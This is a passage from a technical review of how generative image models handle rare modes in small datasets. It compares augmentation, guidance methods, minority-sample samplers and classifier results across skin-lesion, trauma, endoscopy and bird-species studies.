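The generator filled in a new lesion on the background of a real photograph. Adding its images to the training set raised a classifier's accuracy on dermatofibroma from 0.611 to 0.880, or to 0.897 without the final filter. The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from oversampling, because the researchers did not fine-tune the same generator without oversampling. They also did not report how many of the generated lesions were copies.

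SMOTE, an older way to make new rare examples, picks a rare example and one of its nearest rare neighbors and places a new point at random on the line between them. The new points therefore never reach beyond the known cases, and *Bias-Corrected Data Synthesis for Imbalanced Learning* (2025) cites a proof that their density falls to zero near the edge of the region the rare class occupies. SMOTE works badly for photographs because the average of two pictures looks like a double exposure, and a generator fine-tuned on such images would learn to produce them.

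### Transformations that leak

Flipping, shifting or recoloring an image gives a different image with the same label. This adds variety, but only of kinds that a programmer can specify. Shifting a photograph of a lesion moves the lesion within the frame, but doesn't show how that type of lesion looks on another patient.

Augmenting training images is nearly always safe for a classifier, but a generator learns to reproduce the augmentations, which researchers call leakage. If half of its training X-rays are mirrored, about half of the chest X-rays it generates will show the heart on the wrong side.

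A GAN can train on augmented images without learning to reproduce the augmentations. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes adaptive discriminator augmentation, which applies up to 18 kinds of transformation to both real and generated images before the discriminator compares them. The method raises the probability of a transformation when the discriminator begins to overfit. After training, the generator's output is used without any transformation. This works as long as the distribution of the original images can be inferred from the transformed ones. If the method turns only some images by a random number of quarter turns, upright stays the most common orientation, and the generator can match the transformed real images only by producing upright ones. If it makes all four orientations equally common, the generator cannot learn that upright is correct.

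A diffusion model has no second network. One remedy is to tell the model which transformation each training image received and to specify "none" when generating. But a pretrained model has no input for this information, so the developer would have to change its architecture.

### Score Augmentation

Hou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Score Augmentation for Diffusion Models*, transform the noisy image instead of the clean one. Ordinary augmentation shifts a clean image, fills the gap at the edge with zeros, adds noise everywhere and trains the network to recover the shifted image. Score Augmentation adds the noise first and then shifts everything, with the loss

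L = average of ‖D(T(x + n)) − T(x)‖²,

where x is the clean image, n the noise, T the transformation and D the network, which here predicts the clean image rather than the noise.

The order matters because the transformation now changes the noise as well as the image. A shift leaves a strip without noise at the edge, so the network can detect that the image has moved. Generation starts from noise that covers the whole picture, which the network has learned to associate with unshifted images. The network can't detect quarter-turn rotations this way, since rotated noise looks like any other noise.

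Hou and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. These results use one of their noise schedules and no class labels. Cutout blanks a random rectangle of the image.

| Training | FID |
|---|---|
| No augmentation | 4.05 |
| Ordinary shifts and cutouts | 11.02 |
| Score Augmentation with shifts and cutouts | 2.53 |
| The same, with the network told the transformation | 2.48 |
| Score Augmentation with rotations added | 22.90 |
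| The same, with the network told the transformation | 2.21 |

Ordinary augmentation made the model much worse than no augmentation, and so did Score Augmentation when it used rotations without conditioning the model on them. Without rotations, Score Augmentation clearly helped. It also kept FID falling throughout training, while the plain model's FID reached a minimum and then rose. The gain was smaller over a stronger baseline, an established recipe that transforms clean images without the transformations leaking into generated ones. Adding Score Augmentation to that recipe improved FID only from 2.07 to 2.05, though on animal faces it improved FID from 2.65 to 2.30.

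For fine-tuning, Hou and colleagues recommend applying shifts and cutouts without conditioning the network on them, because this leaves a pretrained architecture unchanged. They did not test this recommendation. Their smallest training set had 10,000 images, and they warn that the method can need longer training when data are limited.

Targeted augmentation should help against overfitting to a rare mode, but it doesn't change the mode's weight, so a developer who also wants to raise that weight would have to combine it with oversampling. Even then, a model trained on five lesions could memorize them and draw them in many positions, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison might not detect the copies.

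### What a classifier reveals about a generator

Like per-class FID, a classifier's accuracy can't show whether the generator would produce the rare class at the right rate on its own, because the developer chooses how many pictures of each class to generate.

Adding synthetic rare examples can also improve a classifier merely by giving the rare class more weight. Zhang (2026), in *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?*, separates the effect of these examples into a change in class weight and a mismatch between synthetic and real examples. If the classifier's form can represent the true relationship, ordinary training already aims at the best possible ranking of cases, so synthetic examples can at most reduce random error, and they add bias where they differ from real ones. If the classifier is too simple, changing the balance of classes can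 correct its ranking, so under this theory even exact copies of real rare examples could help. In simulations, however, the gains did not rise steadily with the amount of synthetic data.

The usual measures of generators don't predict how much their images will help a classifier either. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition*, reimplemented seven methods and trained the same classifiers on their output. On Caltech-101, a set of everyday objects, the method with the highest precision (0.82) and recall (0.87) improved accuracy the least, from 50 to 63 percent. Another method, with a recall of 0.33, raised it to 76 percent. The first method pastes part of each original photograph into the new image, which would explain both its high scores and its small benefit.

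Classifier results do give some information about the generator. If generated images help a classifier more than transformed real images do, the generator has added information that the transformed images lack, most likely from pretraining. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) points out that synthetic samples made from the same observations provide no independent information about the population, and its augmentation methods did worse under extreme imbalance. This argument fully applies only to a generator trained on the sample alone. A pretrained generator also draws on its source data, and the experiments below largely test how useful that data is.

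### Results with small rare classes

In *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for FLUX.2 on 20 to 50 images of a single rare class, either a disease in chest X-rays or cracks in magnetic tiles. They then generated about 1,000 images of each class and added them in different amounts to a classifier's training set. The table gives F1, which depends on the cutoff the classifier uses to label an image positive, and PR-AUC, which measures how well it ranks positive cases above negative ones across all cutoffs.

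| Synthetic images per real one | X-ray F1 | X-ray PR-AUC | Tile F1 | Tile PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 0.846 | 0.051 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 0.407 | 0.848 | 0.242 | 0.269 |
| 4 | 0.686 | 0.677 | 0.296 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 0.537 | 0.741 | 0.235 | 0.311 |
| 20, without the real ones | 0.439 | 0.738 | 0.310 | 0.375 |

F1 rose at every ratio on both datasets. On the X-rays, however, the classifier already ranked cases well without synthetic images, and its ranking was worse at the ratio with the best F1. The original classifier found only 13 percent of the diseased cases because it predicted disease too rarely. Lowering its threshold would probably also have raised F1, without any synthetic images. The gain on the X-rays therefore seems to come mostly from the change in class weight that Zhang describes. On the tiles, both measures improved, so the images seem to have added real information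 there. The tile classifier performed best with no real cracks in its training set, which Dushenev and colleagues don't explain. They also didn't compare the adapter with ordinary transformations.

*When Generative Augmentation Hurts* did make that comparison on photographs of 37 cat and dog breeds. The researchers cut three breeds to 20 training images each and five to 50 each, left the others at about 155 each, and added 500 images to each reduced breed. They measured bias as the accuracy gap between the common and reduced breeds.

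| Images added | Accuracy on reduced breeds | Bias gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 12.8 points |
| Ordinary transformations | 79.1% | 14.8 points |
| FastGAN | 77.8% | 15.4 points |
| Stable Diffusion with LoRA | 82.7% | 11.1 points |
| Half FastGAN, half Stable Diffusion | 80.7% | 12.9 points |

FastGAN widened the gap by 20.7 percent, a statistically significant change over three runs. In one run, accuracy on Birman cats dropped from 47.5 to 30 percent. Stable Diffusion narrowed the gap by 13.1 percent, which is promising but not statistically significant. The ordinary transformations widened the gap, even though their FID was close to Stable Diffusion's (94.0 and 95.9, respectively). They probably added little because the classifier's training already included random crops, flips and color changes.

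Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report the most favorable result in *One-shot synthesis of rare gastrointestinal lesions improves diagnostic accuracy and clinical training*. They trained a diffusion model on routine endoscopy images with text descriptions, then froze its weights. For each of four rare conditions, they learned a short list of numbers from a single image to represent the lesion's identity. They varied other features, such as color and location, separately. A classifier trained with the resulting images reached an average PR-AUC of 0.708, compared with 0.612 for the best competing method.

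The comparison with DreamBooth illustrates how fine-tuning reduces variety. DreamBooth's images had a better FID than the frozen model's, 253 versus 280, but the average perceptual distance between DreamBooth's images was only 0.214, compared with 0.489 for the frozen model's. Gastroenterologists who did not know the source of the images rated the frozen model's 2.32 out of 3 and DreamBooth's 2.01.

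Yu and colleagues also used generated images to train five novice endoscopists, who studied one real image of each condition, took a test, studied generated examples and took the test again. The share of cases they found rose from 5 to 70 percent for juvenile polyposis syndrome and from 10 to 100 percent for calcifying fibrous tumor. Practice may explain part of the gain, because the test seems to have had only four images of each condition, the second test reused the same images, and there was no comparison group that studied something else between the tests. Iwanicka and Lu (2026) report a smaller positive result in *Diffusion with Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Improving Rare Retinal Disease Diagnosis*, where a generator trained on as few as 22 images of a disease improved a classifier.

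### The trauma study

Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, tried to improve the software of a robot that looks for injuries after a disaster. They had 362 photographs of 211 subjects, all manikins or actors with makeup wounds. Collecting 8 to 16 usable photographs took about four hours. Five classifiers had to recognize severe bleeding and injuries to the head, torso, arms and legs.

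They expanded each class to 2,000 training images in several ways. The baseline, AugMix, blends several chains of simple transformations of the same photograph and uses no generator. The score was recall averaged over classes, measured on real photographs of subjects the classifier had not seen. The table shows results for a standard image classifier trained end to end. The averages over the five tasks are calculated from the published differences.

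| Source of the added images | Tasks better than AugMix | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Generator guided by features of a real photograph | 3 of 5 | +6.7 points |
| Photograph partly noised and denoised, after DreamBooth fine-tuning | 4 of 5 | +4.2 points |
| Photograph partly noised and denoised | 3 of 5 | +3.8 points |
| GAN trained on the photographs | 3 of 5 | −2.2 points |
| DreamBooth, from a prompt | 2 of 5 | −2.2 points |
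| Fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, from a prompt | 1 of 5 | −4.7 points |
| OpenAI's image generator, from a prompt | 1 of 5 | −13.7 points |

The paper's main conclusion is that no generator beat AugMix on all five tasks. But the three methods that start from a real photograph did better than AugMix on average, while the four that generate from scratch did worse. The first row's average comes almost entirely from one task, where the gain was 32.6 points.

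Both the gains and the losses are uncertain, because the test sets contain about 63 subjects each and the reported errors account for variation from repeated generation but not from the choice of subjects. The results also depend heavily on the classifier. With a classifier built on a frozen pretrained network, OpenAI's generator had the best score on severe bleeding, 82.5 percent. With the end-to-end classifier, its images did 15.2 points worse than AugMix on the same task.

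Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the generated images were too easy to classify. They hand-picked about 50 good images per method and ran them through classifiers trained only on real photographs and their AugMix versions. Recall was between 11 and 45 percent higher on the generated images than on matched real ones, though the paper doesn't state whether these are percentage points. It concludes that the generators mostly produce simplified textbook cases, with clean wounds and good camera angles, and that a classifier learns little from them. Picking images for clarity probably made them easier too, so the figures may overstate the problem for unselected output.

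They repeated the experiment on photographs of welds, starting from 500 real images per class. AugMix scored 80.5 percent and the generators between 75.4 and 77.8. This is weaker evidence against the generators than it appears. A classifier trained on 2,000 real images per class scored only 77.5, and if four times as many real photographs don't help, there is little reason to expect generated ones to.

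### Why the results differ

Generators help most when the target data resembles their pretraining data. On the everyday objects of Caltech-101, every method that Li and colleagues tested improved the classifier, by 13 to 26 points. On photographs of 810 species of animals, plants and fungi, with 5 to 80 images each, every method lowered the classifier's score, from 41.9 percent to between 32.9 and 39.0 percent. When the researchers sorted the same photographs into 123 broader groups, the best method improved the classifier by half a point. The generators could draw an insect but could not reliably draw the details that distinguish one species from its relatives.

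A generator can also safely change a photograph more when the subject is closer to its pretraining data. Most of these methods add noise to a real photograph and then denoise it. With an untuned Stable Diffusion, accuracy on the everyday objects in Caltech-101 rose steadily from 55 to 65 percent as the amount of noise increased. On bird species, heavy noise destroyed the features that identify the species, and only slight changes were safe. A newer generator doesn't solve this. With five images per bird species, images from a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 raised accuracy from 52 to 60 percent, while those from a fine-tuned version 3.5 lowered it to 45 percent. The newer model's birds looked better but had the wrong feather colors and beaks.

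Variety within a class also matters. Magnetic tiles are flat and photographed by a fixed camera, so a crack looks much the same on all of them. The trauma photographs vary in angle, light, clothing, dirt and background, and 362 images can cover few of the combinations. Adding an image that looks like a typical wound therefore helps little, because the difficult cases are atypical.

The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. In the trauma study, classifiers trained only on the real photographs predicted the majority class every time, so almost any method of balancing the classes would have looked successful. That study also compares everything with AugMix, which is a stronger baseline. Dushenev and colleagues' comparison includes no transformed images, and the skin lesion study doesn't test a generator without oversampling. Even a successful generator is a poor substitute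 for real data. On Caltech-101, training on a fifth of the photographs with 20 generated images for each gave an accuracy of 49.6 percent, while training on the full set of photographs with no generated images gave 54.3 percent.

Finally, the generator may have lost the rare variety before it produced any training images, as with FastGAN's tight clusters of cats and DreamBooth's similar-looking lesions. Li and colleagues found signs of the same problem on microscope images of blood cells with five images per type. Changing the photographs slightly with an untuned Stable Diffusion raised accuracy from 60.0 to 70.7 percent. With a fine-tuned model and the same amount of noise, accuracy reached only 61.7 percent. The fine-tuned model had learned the general look of blood cells but blurred the differences between types. *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation*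 (2025) also reports that fine-tuning is often unnecessary. Its method guides an untuned model with transformed real images and achieves up to 10 percent higher accuracy than methods that fine-tune the generator. Fine-tuning did help on the bird species, so it seems worthwhile only when the examples are good enough to teach the distinguishing details. Some lost variety may be recoverable at sampling time, for example by optimizing the starting noises of a batch so that its images differ more from each other.

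### Feeding generated images back into the generator

A developer could also add generated rare images to the generator's own training set and retrain it. The trauma study suggests that the set would fill up with textbook cases. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (November 2026) found that the typical cases can instead disappear over several rounds.

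The researchers used Fashion-MNIST pictures of T-shirts and bags, 20 percent of them bags. In each of six rounds, they trained a new generator from scratch on 128 pictures. In the main experiment, 72 were fresh real pictures and 56 came from the previous generator. To imitate the damage that generated data can suffer before reuse, they added random noise to the generated pictures in the compressed form the generator uses. They counted all bags with a classifier, then counted only typical bags, which the classifier recognized at least as confidently as the median real bag. Typical bags should make up about 10 percent of all pictures.

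After six rounds, the classifier still labeled more than 20 percent of the output as bags, but the share of typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of its proper value, compared with 82 percent without the added noise. On average, the noise raised the share of bags among the 56 reused pictures from 21.8 to 24.0 percent, because the classifier now labeled some T-shirts as bags, and lowered the share of typical bags from 6.5 to 2.8 percent. The reused pictures and the 72 real ones form the next generator's training set, which therefore has about 6.8 percent typical bags instead of 10.

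The researchers repeated the six rounds hundreds of times and counted how often the share of typical bags ended below half its proper value.

| Real pictures per round, of 128 | Noise added to reused pictures | Runs that lost more than half |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | No | 42.2% |
| 72 | No | 8.9% |
| 72 | Yes | 35.4% |
| 112 | Yes | 7.8% |

Real pictures protect the rare mode, but it takes many more damaged generated pictures to give the same protection. The risk is higher for rarer modes. When bags made up 1.25 to 12.5 percent of the pictures, the risk exceeded 20 percent in 15 of 16 settings, even without added noise.

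The sampler can do similar damage. In a simpler test with points in a plane, a standard sampler that adds no fresh noise produced more and more outliers, and by the sixth round they made up 47 percent of its rare samples. Stopping the sampler early reduced that share to 12.5 percent.

These generators were trained from scratch on one pair of classes, and a pretrained generator might keep producing typical bags for longer. But each round here used new real pictures, while a developer with one small set would have to reuse the same ones. Counting the typical bags separately reveals the loss, provided the classifier was trained on enough real bags to recognize a typical one.

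## Steering the model towards rare modes at sampling time

A fine-tuned model's output also depends on its sampler. Without any retraining, the sampler can add a correction, called guidance, to the network's prediction at each denoising step, and it can start from selected noise. Most samplers already use classifier-free guidance, which often removes rare outcomes.

### Classifier-free guidance

A network that supports classifier-free guidance can predict the noise in an image in two ways, with a label or prompt y and without one. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, who introduced the method, combine the two predictions:

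ε̂_w = ε̂(xₜ) + w·(ε̂(xₜ, y) − ε̂(xₜ)).

At w = 1 this is the ordinary conditional prediction. Larger values exaggerate the difference the label makes. Text-to-image samplers often use values around 7, and the class-conditional experiments below use 1.5.

Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unconditional Priors Matter! Improving Conditional Generation of Fine-Tuned Diffusion Models*, describe the result as approximate sampling from a density proportional to

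p(x)·(p(x | y)/p(x))^w.

The ratio in brackets is large for images that are much more typical of y than of the whole collection. By Bayes' rule, it is proportional to p(y | x), so guidance favors images that a classifier would confidently assign to y.

Suppose a collection contains two equally common skin conditions. Lesions are red in 90 percent of the photographs of condition A and brown in 10 percent, and the percentages are reversed for condition B. Half of all lesions are then red and half are brown, so when a user asks for condition A, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for red and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for brown. The odds of red against brown are therefore 9^w to 1.

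| Guidance strength w | Share of brown lesions among images of condition A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 1.2% |
| 3 | 0.14% |
| 7 | 1 in 4.8 million |

The user still gets the requested number of condition A images, but the rare brown lesions disappear from them. Guidance removes these lesions because they resemble condition B, and rarity alone would not have this effect. For example, if 10 percent of condition A's lesions were blue and every other lesion in the collection were red, guidance at w = 2 would raise the share of blue lesions from 10 to 19 percent. The rare forms most at risk are therefore those that people confuse with another disease, and these are also the forms a diagnostic program most needs examples of.

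Guidance also narrows each mode. If a feature is normally distributed within a class and varies much more widely across the collection, guidance divides its standard deviation within the class by about √w. At w = 1.5, the share of images more than two original standard deviations from the class average falls from 4.6 to 1.4 percent. Real samplers only approximate the guided density, so these figures are more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size.

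### Why guidance works badly after fine-tuning

The guidance formula can also be written as w·ε̂(xₜ, y) − (w − 1)·ε̂(xₜ), so guidance multiplies any error in the unconditional prediction by w − 1. This factor is 0.5 at w = 1.5 and 6 at w = 7.

Fine-tuned models make poor unconditional predictions. Developers usually drop the label from only 5 to 20 percent of the training examples, so the model learns to predict without labels from a fraction of an already small dataset. Unconditional prediction is also harder to learn, because the whole dataset is more varied than any one class. *Domain Guidance* (Zhong, Zhang et al., 2025) reports that an ImageNet model fine-tuned on photographs of cars had an FID of 6.57 with labels and 22.8 without.

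Phunyaphibarn and colleagues generated 5,000 images from each of several models without a prompt and computed the inception score, which is higher when a classifier recognizes the images confidently and finds many different subjects among them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 14.1. Three models that other researchers had fine-tuned from versions of Stable Diffusion scored 9.1, 5.9 and 2.7. Part of the drop may reflect narrower training data. For example, the model that scored 9.1 specializes in showing single objects from new angles.

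Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned a separate unconditional model on bird photographs and used it to guide the conditional one. The longer they fine-tuned the unconditional model, the worse the guided images became, which they attribute to forgetting and overfitting.

### Using the pretrained model as the unconditional part

Domain Guidance, the method that Zhong and colleagues propose, takes the unconditional prediction from the original pretrained model:

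ε̂_w = ε̂_source(xₜ) + w·(ε̂(xₜ, y) − ε̂_source(xₜ)).

They show that this equals ordinary guidance plus an extra term, (w − 1) times the gradient of log p(target | xₜ). This term pushes each sample toward images from the target collection rather than the pretraining data. Each step still needs two network evaluations, but the computer has to hold two models in memory.

The original experiment fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained model on seven datasets, including food, birds, cars, fungi and paintings, and generated 10,000 images for each with w = 1.5. *DogFit* (Bahram, Shateri and Granger, 2025) repeated the comparison with the same pretrained model and added its own method. The table averages the original results over seven datasets and the repeated results over five.

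| Method | Zhong and colleagues: FID | Precision | Recall | Bahram and colleagues: FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no guidance | 18.65 | 0.470 | 0.621 | 19.14 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Classifier-free guidance | 13.69 | 0.559 | 0.604 | 14.46 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Domain Guidance | 11.55 | 0.646 | 0.590 | 13.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| DogFit | – | – | – | 12.34 | 0.79 | 0.59 |

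In both experiments, classifier-free guidance improved FID but lowered recall, and Domain Guidance had a larger effect on both. Zhong and colleagues' averages show a small loss of recall with Domain Guidance, although they write that it raises precision without compromising recall. The loss was larger on the fungi dataset, which they describe as highly imbalanced. Compared with classifier-free guidance, Domain Guidance improved FID on that dataset from 15.29 to 12.22 but lowered recall from 0.711 to 0.638. On the birds, Bahram and colleagues measured a recall of 0.81 without guidance and 0.68 with Domain Guidance. Recall changes little when a model loses a rare mode, so these figures may understate how much guidance harms rare modes.

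Phunyaphibarn and colleagues tested the same replacement on larger systems. Versatile Diffusion generates variations of a given picture and descends from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Using Stable Diffusion 1.4's unconditional prediction lowered Versatile Diffusion's FID from 8.38 to 6.68. Using the unconditional prediction of PixArt-α, an unrelated model with a different architecture, lowered it further, to 6.29. The benefit therefore seems to come from using a competent general model as a reference, which need not be the fine-tuned model's ancestor. The paper reports no recall or coverage, so it gives no evidence about the variety of the images.

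It also fine-tuned an ImageNet model on three datasets. The replacement improved FID on scenes (17.12 to 14.51) and food (18.31 to 17.67) but not on everyday objects (24.05 to 24.15). Phunyaphibarn and colleagues suggest that the everyday objects dataset was small enough for the model to learn the unconditional part properly. Zhong and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well. They also found the smallest gain on everyday objects, but their largest gains, more than 30 percent, came on birds and cars, which are much smaller datasets than scenes and food.

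Phunyaphibarn and colleagues found that using the pretrained model for the unconditional prediction helps less with fine-tuning methods that add trainable modules to a frozen model, because these methods degrade that prediction less. The evidence for LoRA is mixed. Zhong and colleagues tested two ready-made LoRA adapters for Stable Diffusion XL and measured how well the images matched their prompts. Switching the adapter off for the unconditional prediction raised the score from 27.2 to 35.2 for a chalkboard style but only from 34.9 to 35.0 for a yarn style.

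### What this does to rare modes

It might seem that bringing back the pretrained model would also bring back the modes that fine-tuning lost. The formula implies the opposite. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues write the guided density as

p_source(x)^(1−w)·p(x | y)^w.

For w above 1, the exponent of the source density is negative, so the sampler moves away from images that are likely under the source model. Guidance therefore exaggerates every change fine-tuning has made to the mode weights. Suppose 8 percent of a source model's faces wear glasses, and fine-tuning on sketches has reduced that to 2 percent. By this formula, the share falls to about 1 percent at w = 1.5 and to 0.1 percent at w = 3. If fine-tuning on a hospital's images has raised the share showing a disease from 0.5 to 5 percent, guidance at w = 1.5 raises it to about 15 percent.

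Domain Guidance could therefore help the model generate a rare mode that is more common in the target sample than in the source, although the model would then generate that mode too often. It should speed up the loss of a mode that the target sample lacks. No experiment has tested either prediction directly. Requesting each mode by its label avoids the problem if the labels distinguish the modes, because guidance then changes only the mixture within each label.

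### DogFit

DogFit moves the guidance from the sampler into the training loss. Instead of the noise ε, the network learns to predict

ε′ = ε + (w − 1)·(ε̂(xₜ, y) − ε̂_source(xₜ)),

and training treats the bracket as a constant when it computes the gradient. The fine-tuned network then produces guided images with one evaluation per step instead of two, which halves the cost of sampling.

With a fixed w, the effective guidance is stronger than w suggests, because the bracket contains the network's own, already guided prediction. If training reaches the minimum of this loss, the prediction satisfies

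ε̂(xₜ, y) = ε̂_source(xₜ) + (1/(2 − w))·(ε̄ − ε̂_source(xₜ)),

where ε̄ is the unguided conditional prediction. A training value of 1.5 therefore corresponds to a sampling strength of 2, and 1.75 corresponds to 4. At w = 2 the formula breaks down. Bahram and colleagues found that the FID of the fixed version gets worse more sharply than that of Domain Guidance as w rises. They suspect that training on strongly guided targets teaches the network unnatural images, but the feedback in the formula may contribute.

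The second version avoids the feedback by giving the network w as an input and computing the bracket from the prediction at w = 1. Training draws w at random, mostly between 1 and 2, so the user can choose the strength when generating. This version's average FID was 12.63, close to the fixed version's 12.34.

DogFit's advantage depends on the pretrained model. On SiT, a similar network trained with flow matching, classifier-free guidance had a better average FID (10.73) than Domain Guidance (11.16) or the fixed version of DogFit (10.91). On face photographs, DogFit was worse than plain fine-tuning (12.44 versus 7.63). The SiT results for Domain Guidance need checking because on three of the six datasets they match another method's to two decimal places.

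The most useful finding for rare modes is that recall improved when Bahram and colleagues switched the guidance off for the noisier part of training. The improvement was largest on faces, cars and everyday objects, where the target images have a similar overall structure to the source images. This fits the theory of speciation, in which a sample's mode is determined at high noise, so guidance at low noise can sharpen the details without influencing the choice of mode. When the guidance stayed off for too long, the model behaved like one fine-tuned without guidance.

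### Guidance toward unusual samples

Some samplers aim for images that are unlikely under the model. *Don't Play Favorites* (Um, Lee and Ye, 2023) is based on the observation that diffusion models replace unusual features with common ones when they denoise a very noisy image in a single step. A face with glasses or a hat, for example, tends to lose them. To compute an image's minority score, the method adds noise to the image, has the model reconstruct it in one step, and measures the distance between the original and the reconstruction. With squared error as the distance, the score is proportional to the model's squared error in predicting the noise.

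Their method, minority guidance, has three steps:

1. Compute the minority score of every training image and sort the scores into levels.
2. Train a classifier to predict the level from a noised image.
3. During sampling, add w times the gradient of the classifier's log-probability for a chosen level to the score.

The classifier is the weak point for small datasets because it needs many real images. Training it on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels took 40 days on one graphics processor.

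Um and Ye (2024), in *Self-Guided Generation of Minority Samples Using Diffusion Models*, removed the classifier. At each step, the sampler estimates the clean image from the current noisy one, adds noise to that estimate, and reconstructs it a second time. The distance between the two estimates, L̃(xₜ), plays the role of the minority score. The sampler then moves a little in the direction that increases it, which amounts to sampling from a density proportional to

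p(xₜ)·e^(L̃(xₜ)),

with a further factor in the exponent to set the strength. Applying the correction at only one step in five keeps the extra cost low.

Both papers measure FID against only the most unusual real images, not the whole dataset. Um and Ye report these results:

| Sampler | FID, celebrity faces | FID, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4 | 63.3 |
| Minority guidance | 27.3 | 41.8 |
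| Self-guided | 18.6 | 35.8 |

The methods clearly make unusual images more common. Um and colleagues also tested minority guidance on 13,640 brain scans, where the unusual scans show degeneration such as severe tissue loss. FID against the unusual scans improved from 21.7 to 19.7, and recall rose from 0.37 to 0.47. But on the bedroom images, recall fell from 0.16 to 0.10, so the unusual images covered less of the real variety than those from ordinary sampling.

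### Three problems with seeking low density

**Low-density regions also contain defective images.** A badly drawn image can be as improbable as an image of a rare disease. Um and Ye warn that directly lowering the likelihood of a noisy image can lead the sampler away from realistic images, so they use the distance between reconstructions instead. This doesn't fully solve the problem. When they kept the guidance strength constant during sampling, precision was only 0.56, so almost half of the generated images fell outside the range of the real ones. Reducing the strength as the noise level fell raised precision to 0.87 but slightly worsened FID, from 34.0 to 37.8.

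The score also rises with image complexity, which can be mistaken for rarity. In the bedroom dataset, the highest-scoring images show cluttered rooms, which are hard to reconstruct. A photo of a rare disease that leaves a smooth, simple patch on the skin might score lower than a photo of a common disease with a ruler beside it.

Steering at sampling time can only amplify modes that the model still represents. The extra factor in the density multiplies a mode's odds, so the result depends on how often the model already generates that mode, and a mode with no probability stays at zero. A factor of 5.2 raises a mode from 1 to 5 percent, but if fine-tuning has cut the mode to 0.01 percent, the same factor raises it only to 0.05 percent.

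Memorization may reverse the effect. The minority score reflects the model's own prediction error, so it is low for any image that the model has memorized and can reconstruct almost perfectly. If a model has memorized the five photographs of a rare condition, they would score low, as common images do, and guidance would steer away from them. Neither paper's main experiments cover this case, since they use models trained on large collections rather than fine-tuned on a few images.

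The right steering strength depends on how common the rare mode should be, and neither the methods nor their evaluation provides that information. As Um and Ye raised the strength from 0 to 6, FID against the unusual images kept improving, from 84.5 to 34.0. A model that produced only unusual images could score very well on this measure while badly misrepresenting the population.

This matters less when the images are only used to train a classifier. Adding 50,000 self-guided faces to a classifier's training set raised its average F1 over 40 facial attributes from 0.746 to 0.757, while adding 50,000 ordinary generated faces lowered it to 0.742.

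### Choosing the starting noise

If a sampler adds no fresh noise during denoising, the starting noise alone determines the image. Each mode then corresponds to a region of starting noise whose probability equals the mode's share of the output, for example 1 percent for a mode that the model generates 1 percent of the time. A developer who can find a rare mode's region can generate that mode at will by drawing the starting noise from it.

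Samuel and colleagues (2023) used this idea to search for better starting noise, but Um and Ye point out that the search needs a set of high-quality pictures of the concept.

Koh and Jeong (2026), in *Improving Diffusion-Based Augmentation for Data-Scarce Image Classification*, study models that have already adapted to as little as one photograph per class. Such a model tends to generate the same picture repeatedly. When prompted for a flower "against a brick wall", it often generated the flower without the wall.

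Their remedy, repulsive noise optimization, adjusts the starting noise before denoising begins. It takes five random noises at a time. For each noise i, the model predicts in one step the clean image it would lead to under the requested prompt, ẑⁱ. For the other four, it predicts the images they would lead to under the prompt used for fine-tuning, ẑₐʲ. These four predictions serve as fixed examples of what the model repeats. The method then changes the noises to reduce

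L = average of sim(ẑⁱ, ẑₐʲ) over all pairs i ≠ j,

where sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for predictions that point in the same direction. An earlier method also included a term that pulled each noise back toward its original prediction. Oh and colleagues left that term out because it returned the images to the repeated pattern.

They usually combine this with a second technique that copies details of the object, such as feather texture, from a real photograph into the corresponding part of the generated image. The table shows results for the 83 bird species and 37 kinds of flower that have a single photograph each. The Vendi score estimates the number of distinct images among the 50 generated for each class. Accuracy is that of a classifier trained with the generated images.

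| Method | Birds: Vendi | Birds: accuracy | Flowers: Vendi | Flowers: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model only | 7.46 | 37.8% | 3.25 | 64.4% |
| Repulsive noise only | – | 37.2% | – | 61.4% |
| Copied details only | 7.89 | 39.5% | 3.60 | 69.1% |
| Both | 8.28 | 41.1% | 4.91 | 72.0% |

Repulsive noise alone made the classifier slightly worse on these classes, so varied images helped only when they also had the right details. The gain in variety is also modest. Even with both techniques, 50 generated pictures of a flower contain about as much variety as five distinct ones.

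As Oh and colleagues increased the repulsion, the layouts became more varied, but the birds and flowers began to lose the features of their species. The best setting ranged from 3 small optimization steps for birds to 30 larger ones for flowers, so a new dataset would need its own tuning. Much of the added variety is probably in the background and the pose, because a single photograph contains no information about how the species varies.

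They also generated all their images with a guidance strength of 7, which by itself makes images more alike. Their ablations do not vary this setting, so it is unclear how much of the repetition a lower strength alone would have removed.

### Reaching a known share

A developer who knows the right share of a rare mode can correct the output without a special sampler. Suppose a model generates a skin condition in 0.7 percent of its images and a hospital's records put the true share at 2 percent. The developer can generate images with ordinary sampling, run a classifier on them, keep every image of the condition and keep a random 35 percent of the rest. This requires generating about 2.9 images for each one kept. Unlike guidance, it preserves the variety within each mode, provided the classifier doesn't miss the condition's unusual cases. However, very rare modes require a lot of sampling.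 If the model generates a mode once in 10,000 images, the developer has to generate about a million images to get a hundred examples, and some of the images the classifier picks out will be false positives.

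## Fine-tuning for extreme values

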